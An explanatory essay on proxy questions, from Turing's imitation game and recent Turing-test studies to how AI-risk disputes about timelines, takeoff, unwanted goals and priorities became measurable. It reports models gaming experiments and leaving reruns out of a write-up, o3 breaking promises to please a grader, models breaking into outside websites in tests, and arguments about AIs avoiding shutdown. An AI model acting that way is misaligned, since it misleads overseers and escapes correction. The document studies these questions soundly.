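In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Many American psychologists were similarly trying to avoid talk of inner states at the time. Turing's replacement is a *proxy question*, a testable question used in place of one that is vague or that people cannot test. Machines have now passed, but people still argue about whether machines think.

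### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. He objected to answering the original by defining "machine" and "think" according to ordinary usage, because the answer would then depend on an opinion poll, which he called absurd.

In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator sends them typed questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, the machine plays against a man instead of a woman. Most researchers now use one machine and one person of either sex, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

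Typing hides voices and bodies, so a machine is not at a disadvantage for lacking human skin, but the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem and adds 34,957 to 70,764. The addition takes about 30 seconds, and the answer is wrong by 100. Turing did not point out the error, but he later suggested that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

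Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, computers storing about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He also predicted that by then people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Both predictions were too early, and he greatly underestimated the storage needed. Llama 3.1, one of the first models to pass, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at the usual 16 binary digits each take up more than 6,000 times the storage he predicted.

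### A definition, a sufficient sign or a change of subject

Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he spent much of the paper answering people who denied that machines could think. He admitted that he could not completely abandon the old question, because people would disagree about whether the new one was a suitable substitute.

Turing probably treated success in the game as a sufficient sign of thought rather than a definition of it. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, so it could lose the game and still think. He thought this a very strong objection, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. On this reading, playing well is enough because people rely on the same kind of evidence when they judge one another.

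The two readings are consistent if Turing meant that the word "think" had no settled use for machines in 1950. A machine that played the imitation game well would then give people a reason to extend the word to it, as he predicted they would, but would not oblige them to.

### What the game leaves out

The British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had already demanded more in a 1949 lecture. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. He argued that a machine could easily signal pleasure or grief without feeling either.

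Turing replied that, taken strictly, Jefferson's objection means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. The same applies to people, so everyone would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. People avoid this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing then imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. It agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep answering like this.

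This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but Jefferson could ask for less than that. He has only conversation to judge a machine by, but he also knows that other people have brains like his and grew up much as he did. Turing also wrote that nobody needed to solve the mysteries of consciousness before answering his new question. That is true, but it doesn't answer Jefferson's question.

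In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass Turing's test by looking up stored answers. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed. The machine finds one that matches what the interrogator has typed so far and sends the next line. All the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

The usual reply is that nobody could build a machine that looks up whole conversations. If a conversation lasts 1,000 characters and, on average, only two characters could sensibly come next at each point, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10³⁰¹, while the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised the lookup objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good output and intelligence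 are different things. He is right if the game is meant as a definition of intelligence. If it is meant only as a sign of intelligence, size does matter, because a machine that passes in the real world must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations, though it isn't necessarily thinking.

John Searle objected in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined sitting in a closed room, using an English rulebook to answer notes in Chinese. He would match the shapes of the characters and send out replies that Chinese readers took for a native speaker's, without knowing what any of them meant. A computer running the rulebook as a program does nothing more than he does.

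Critics answered that the man is only one part of a system. The man, rulebook and notes together might understand Chinese, just as a brain can although no single brain cell does. Searle replied that he could memorize the rulebook, leave the room and still not understand a word. His critics can respond that his head would then contain a second set of abilities he can't access. No test result could settle this disagreement, because Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect.

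### Tests with real interrogators

In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed Turing's test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and its ignorance, and it fooled a third of the judges. To pass, it had to fool them only 30% of the time, a threshold the organisers took from Turing's forecast.

Large language models, which learn to produce text from huge numbers of examples, did much better. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk to one person or chatbot for five minutes and judge whether it was human. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules.

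This format is easier for machines than Turing's, because the interrogator never compares a machine with a person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-party version in 2025 and reported it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. There were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

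Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it recent news and facts that the human participants would know. In some games they also told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, a persona they had picked from five prompts in an earlier trial. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

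| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed would pick the machine as the human half the time, so a result near 50% could mean that the interrogators were not trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. The interrogators usually identified it as the machine, so they could tell some machines from humans. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, they picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

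The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the result, since every program needs instructions and a model without any would say it was an AI. They think it matters, though, that the models could not work out on their own how to seem human. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have scored as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play a 19-year-old who uses slang.

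Both models met the 30% standard overall even without the persona, though not among the undergraduates. But ELIZA came within seven points of it, so the standard is too low to mean much.

Five minutes is also short, but tripling the time did not help people identify the language models. In a follow-up, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human 59% of the time, Llama 3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%.

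Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended the method beyond conversation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including captioning images and estimating colours, with 37 AI systems and 1,916 human judges.

### What the interrogators were looking for

Turing expected questions about poetry, chess and arithmetic, but in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, although few did so.

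Ignorance had become a sign of being human, and interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were right more often than most. Some people judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a witness seems, not how intelligent it is. More exactly, it tests how well the witness fits the interrogator's picture of people and machines, which is why an interrogator can pick a machine over a real person as the human. In 1950, lack of intelligence was the main thing that would have given a machine away, so a test of seeming human was nearly a test of intelligence. That is no longer true, because a machine that answers every question perfectly now gives itself away.

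### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego returned to the original question in a slightly different form. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they argued that language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI). They began with a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

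They gave Turing's test only a small part in their argument. According to Johnson, who described their article for the University of California, they sorted the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, as in the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they did not require because few people achieve it. They thought the best models had reached the first two levels.

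They argued, as Turing had in reply to Jefferson, that people credit one another with intelligence on the basis of behaviour alone, so it would be unfair to ask more of a machine. They also rejected the requirement that an intelligent machine have a body or set its own goals. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

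Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that this weakens the meaning of AGI. The term originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and they see no evidence that any system has it. They cite Goostman as proof that the Turing test is easy to game. They also mention an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including new photographs. This did not show that the pigeons could reason abstractly, so similar behaviour can come from very different processes.

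Some of these objections concern how well models perform, and others concern the process behind the performance. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and that their solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombined known techniques. Those objections are weaker now that AI systems have solved much harder and more famous problems. They also cited a comparison in which people and models often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but the models, unlike the people, stayed confident when there was little evidence. Better models may remove that difference too. No improvement in performance would answer the pigeon argument, but critics who use it against a particular machine have to say which process is missing and why it matters.

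Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts. Chen and colleagues complain of "hypotheses that retreat before each new success". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that Chen's group moved the goal closer. The philosopher Daniel Story gave an example of this in the Daily Nous comments, where he pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand as biased towards humans when critics mention cognitive tasks that involve moving a body.

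One way to avoid such accusations is to fix the criterion in advance. The forum post *AGI is Here* comes close to this by assessing the models of February 2026 against what its writer would have expected of AGI in 2018: reasoning, planning, achieving goals and being able to attempt most human tasks. Only the last was open to serious debate. But the writer reconstructed this list from memory after the models appeared, and a list written in 2018 would be better evidence.

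Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* recommends dropping the question and describing clearly what the machines do. Turing also proposed replacing the question, but he hoped his substitute would make people more willing to speak of thinking machines, while this one is meant to make them stop.

### Consciousness and moral status

People are again asking Jefferson's question about whether machines can feel, now separately from whether they can think. The answer matters in practice because, if an AI system can suffer, people may have obligations to it regardless of how it performs on intelligence tests.

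In January 2026, Anthropic published a document setting out the values it wants its Claude models to have. The company wrote that it was unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. On October 8 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective November 12. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. To enforce it, the company relies on a feature introduced in August 2025 that lets some models end a conversation as a last resort. They are not allowed to do so if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

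Goa also reports that in 2025 Kyle Fish, who studies model welfare at Anthropic, put the probability that Claude was conscious at 15%, and that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave 15–20% for itself. The model's figure is weak evidence, because the model learned to talk about consciousness from human writing and Anthropic's training. Jefferson had made the same point about machines that only signal their feelings.

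Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, opposes this whole approach. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he states that AIs are not conscious and are "internally hollow". He also argues that systems more capable than people will be very hard to control, and perhaps impossible if they have learned in training that they may be conscious and have rights. He repeated his opposition in a podcast interview, which TechSpot covered in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

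The second argument doesn't depend on the first, because a machine that believed it had rights might be hard to control whether or not it was conscious. But if it were conscious, people would have to weigh that danger against the harm they might do to it, so Suleyman still needs his first claim to conclude that they lose nothing by ignoring its welfare. His argument about control also applies more directly to what Anthropic tells Claude in training than to a rule about how customers behave. Someone could accept the rule as an easy precaution and still want the company to change the training document.

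The two sides also have no agreed test. According to 虎嗅's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), a Chinese news report, Suleyman wrote in November that anyone with evidence that an AI is conscious must publish it at once. But he would presumably not accept a model's conversation as evidence, however convincing, and scientists do not agree on what to look for inside the model. The two sides would need to agree on a new proxy question before they knew the answer.

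### What an answer to a proxy question can settle

A pass is strong evidence of thought only if machines that don't think would rarely pass. Suppose somebody in 1950 considers it equally likely that a future machine will think or not, and expects a thinking machine to pass 90% of the time and an unthinking one 1% of the time. If the machine passes, they should put the probability that it thinks at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%. If they later come to believe that unthinking programs trained on enormous amounts of human writing would pass 60% of the time, they should lower the probability for the same pass to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

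Maudlin illustrates this point with apples. Shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once they learn that many people have been working hard to make imitations.

Chen and colleagues could object that the 60% figure depends on assuming that such programs do not think, which is the question at issue. Neither side can measure the figure. Doctors who use blood pressure as a proxy for stroke risk can check it against the strokes patients later have. To check Turing's proxy similarly, researchers would need an independent way to tell which machines think, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

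Passing the test therefore seems to have changed few minds. Chen and colleagues place it at the bottom of their scale, Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismiss it, and Jones and Bergen, who ran the test, doubt that it measures intelligence. But it did separate people who had seemed to agree. While no machine could hold a conversation, those who cared about ability, about understanding and about feeling could all say that machines did not think, without having to choose between these meanings of "think". This is why Turing's second forecast has come half true. People casually say that a chatbot is thinking, but anyone who insists that it really does can still expect disagreement.

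The charge of moving the goalposts is unfair to critics who stated their demands early. Jefferson said that a machine would need to have feelings before Turing had published the game, and Searle and Block had argued that passing would not be enough over forty years before a language model passed. The charge is fairer against people who add conditions afterwards. The forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, for example, argues that we shouldn't say AI has passed until it does so under further conditions. Even so, Turing left many details open, including how expert the interrogators should be, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest trying experts, cash rewards and games that last for hours.

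People can also have good reasons to change a criterion after a machine meets it. Many once believed that playing chess well required general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching huge numbers of positions. This showed that general intelligence wasn't required, so it was reasonable to give chess less weight afterward. Chen and colleagues' complaint is strongest against a critic who changes the criterion every time a machine succeeds and never names a result that would count as evidence of intelligence.

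## Are disputes about AI risk being reformulated?

For about twenty years, people have argued about whether advanced AI could endanger humanity, and how soon and how suddenly that could happen. Researchers have recently replaced some of the broad questions with ones they can answer by measurement, as Turing did with "Can machines think?" This has happened in four long-running disputes, and in each the new question leaves out part of the old one.

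| Dispute | Older question | Newer question | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When will AI match people at everything? | How long a task can AI complete, and how fast is that length growing? | Whether AI can learn a job as people do |
| Takeoff | Will AI become superhuman suddenly or gradually? | How much does AI speed up AI research? | Whether one group could gain power over everyone else |
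| Goals | Will trained systems acquire goals nobody intended? | Does a model act on its beliefs about what earns reward? | What it would do if nobody were grading it |
| Priorities | Do present harms matter more than a possible catastrophe? | How fast will AI spread, and which policies make sense either way? | How to divide limited money and attention |

### From a date to a trend

Forecasters used to ask AI researchers when machines would match people. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 researchers, whose combined answer gave a 50% chance that AI could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The answer depended heavily on the wording. When the organisers asked other researchers about automating every *occupation*, the combined answer was 2116, although occupations consist of tasks.

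METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures something narrower. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists this limit as about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. The limit grew about 1,400-fold in roughly four years, doubling every four to five months. If that growth continued, the limit would reach a month of working hours about a year and a half later.

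People who disagree about the future can agree on these measurements, but nobody knows what task length would make a system human-level. METR's tasks have clear instructions and easily checked results, unlike much of people's work, and most employers want more than 50% reliability. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 40 standard tests into a single index to avoid relying on one kind of task, but no score on that index marks the arrival of human-level AI either.

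The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long stressed learning on the job, an ability that these measures mostly miss. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of companies that built practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this approach made no sense if a system that learns like a person was close. By November 2026 he had changed his forecast and expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by 2030. Yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

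### From takeoff to the automation of research

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about what would happen once AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought that one system might use each improvement to find the next and get far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson expected many firms to build on one another's small advances, so that no single project got far ahead. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011. Its sponsor's notice on the page for *Noam Brown* (Patel 2026) advertised a sequel for October 2026, with a new panel.

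Paul Christiano, who argued with Yudkowsky about the same question in 2021, had already made it more precise. He asked whether the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He expected that it would, which would give people some years of very rapid growth as a warning. Yudkowsky expected little warning of that kind.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer-term event on which they disagreed, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. If we take the chances as 8% and 16%, this result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so someone who had found the two men equally credible should then have favoured him by about two to one. The result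 was weak evidence about takeoff, because AI can improve quickly at mathematics without outpacing the rest of the world overall.

Most of the argument is now about AI research. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a possible loop in which more capable AI does more research, and that research produces more capable AI. If the loop needs no human help, people call it *recursive self-improvement*.

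A simple calculation shows when such a loop would speed up. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each round of improvement doubles their working speed. The next round is usually harder, because the easiest improvements are found first. If it needs 1.6 times as much work, it takes 0.8 times as long, so rounds that start at 12 months shrink to 9.6, then 7.7, and so on. Any number of such rounds would fit into five years, unless something else set a limit. If each round instead needs 2.4 times as much work as the last, the rounds lengthen to 14.4 and then 17.3 months, and progress slows. On this model, the old dispute becomes one about whether each round needs more or less than twice as much work as the one before.

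Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, disagreed on Patel's podcast in November 2026 about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", Erdil's term for a loop that speeds up on fixed computing power and data (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). It might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance within three years and did not think the evidence justified more, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

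### Two measurements of AI research

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can do such research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the researchers chose a recent human invention, a way for a model to learn from its own mistakes in the later stages of training. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the method, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent something as good. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

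Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, or 15% after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's technique did not help at all. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable described some reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. Newer models also failed to match the human paper, though they had probably seen it during training, so carrying out an idea was difficult as well as finding one.

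Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have. Their study covers a single invention, which is a small sample, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two more case studies with a similar outcome. The agents did the engineering without help, but the people who had written unpublished papers on the same questions rejected the agents' answers.

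A month later METR published a result that seems to point the other way. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

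The two results are compatible. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of them spent programming, and AI cuts the programming to almost nothing. Research then goes about twice as fast, even if people still need the other five days to choose ideas and judge results. But those five days limit any further gain. Making ten years of progress in six months would require a twentyfold speed-up, leaving people at most half a day for the work that now takes them five. Epoch AI tested the part of the work that determines whether a doubling can grow into something like a twentyfold speed-up.

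Other researchers have split the question further. Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a workshop the center held in July 2025 to look for the assumptions behind experts' disagreements and for new evidence that would bear on them.

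None of these measurements covers Yudkowsky's greatest worry, that whoever controlled the fastest system, or the system itself, could overpower everyone else. Christiano now shares much of that worry. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Someone can expect steady progress and still think the danger is close. The speed of research at one company also does not show how far it is ahead of its rivals, or whether a foreign government could steal its models, which Christiano also fears.

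### Experiments on unwanted goals

The dispute about goals began with theoretical arguments. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help a system achieve almost any goal. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training could produce a system that behaved well only to get through training. Sceptics could answer that nobody had seen such a system.

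Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

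Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that forced a choice between finishing the job and keeping a promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores the grader, believing that the grader would approve should not make it break the promise more often.

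The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. In 14 programming tests on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers.

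Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model can recognise a test. When the prompt instead said that the grader and the users wanted different things, some models chose what the users wanted because they expected the real graders to reward it. Reading a model's written reasoning also misses some actions aimed at the grader. In one set of tests, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in about 31% of cases but took actions aimed at it in about 40%.

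The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a replication attempt that did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the finding about o3, but it is a reason to doubt that every amount of reinforcement learning produces the effect.

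Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from *reward-hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by a method its designers did not intend. In a well-known case, a program that was supposed to win a boat race went in circles collecting points. It was hacking its reward with no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. People who use the two terms interchangeably can easily have a verbal dispute about whether a model is misbehaving.

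Højmark and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for seeking reward. A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. Their definition covers both because the two look alike while somebody is grading. The older argument was mainly about the second kind, since a model with another aim has no reason to behave once nobody can correct it. The experiment made part of the old question testable, but it did not settle whether models seek reward to protect another aim, which is the most worrying part.

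### Why a trait spreads in training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations proposed a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They described quantitative measurements as "common ground" for testing the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject. One of their predictions is that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking.

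A made-up example shows why. If a model practises 100 times in one setting, a trick that works only there and a habit of asking what the grader wants can each be rewarded 100 times. If it practises twice in each of 50 settings, a trick that works in just one of them can be rewarded only twice, but the habit can still be rewarded 100 times. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

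Another group has borrowed Price's equation from biologists who study altruism. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and training makes flattering answers 1.2 times as common and the others 0.8 times as common. The covariance of flattery and success is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so flattery rises from 50% of answers to 60%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tests the equation on a very simple program. The program's rewards depended only on the quality of its actions, but the experimenters made another trait more common among the good actions. That trait also spread, though it earned no reward itself, and its rise closely matched the equation.

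As with the fast deer, the covariance alone does not identify the cause. The experimenters knew the cause in their simple program because they had built it in. To find the cause in a large model, somebody has to change the trait or the reward and see what happens, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs.

These researchers are still interested in the original question. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research 2026) lists among the organisation's central questions whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, meaning preferences at odds with what their developers intend. Apollo moved away from testing current models because such tests cannot show what the next generation will do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. An experiment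 on today's models can therefore fail to change either side's view if they disagree mainly about whether the results will apply to later models.

### Present harms and catastrophe

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that imagined future risks distracted people from real harms. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. The dispute was largely about priorities, so a forecast alone could not settle it.

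By 2025 people usually contrasted a different pair of views. In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and expected its main effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They recommended making society more resilient to accidents and misuse. Kokotajlo and colleagues published "AI 2027" in the same month. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, superintelligence follows within months, and in one of two endings the AI kills nearly everyone.

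Members of both groups published a statement of common ground in November 2025. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that current AI is a normal technology, and that AI able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what its developers intend, that governments should be able to track what AI companies are doing, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed about how soon the strongest systems would come and how much a sudden increase in ability would change the world outside the laboratory.

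This reframing is useful because the two groups can now watch the same things, such as how quickly businesses adopt AI. But it mostly replaces a dispute about what matters with one about speed. A government with a limited budget still has to choose between helping people whom a faulty system has already harmed and preparing for a disaster that may never come. Gebru and Bender did not sign the statement, and it gives them little reason to change their view.

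Some critics reject the experts' framing altogether. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026) discusses admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into outside websites during internal security tests. He writes that some people take this to mean that the companies test their models carelessly, others that the models are about to escape control, and that cynics regard the admissions as publicity stunts.

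### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most systematic attempt to find out why the two sides disagree. In 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks. The worried participants were experts on AI or its risks, and most of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events. The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something nearly as bad) by 2100.

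| Group | Median before discussion | Median after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point, so they did not mainly disagree about the next few years.

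The two groups gave much closer estimates for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics tended to think that such changes would come slowly and that people would have time to respond, so the gap depended partly on the period the question covered. The organisers chose these twenty-two people because they disagreed, and the group is too small to show what experts in general think. But its members had read the arguments carefully and had plenty of opportunity to change their minds.

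In June 2026 the institute published forecasts from a larger panel on a more precise version of the old timing question. The institute asked when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on timing, although the people and the question were different from those in 2023. The panel answered in April and May, before METR reported on Anthropic and before most of the year's advances in mathematics.

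### Whether agreement on pacing is a truce

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter resembles a truce in that people can work together on it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 5% can want these tools as much as someone who thinks it is 50%.

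Physicists could keep their truce over quantum mechanics because their calculations came out the same whatever they believed. A truce over building ways to pause AI could end when somebody proposes using them, because the decision about when to pause depends on people's estimates of the risk. On Patel's podcast, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially.

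In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require frontier AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testers and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also let the government block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

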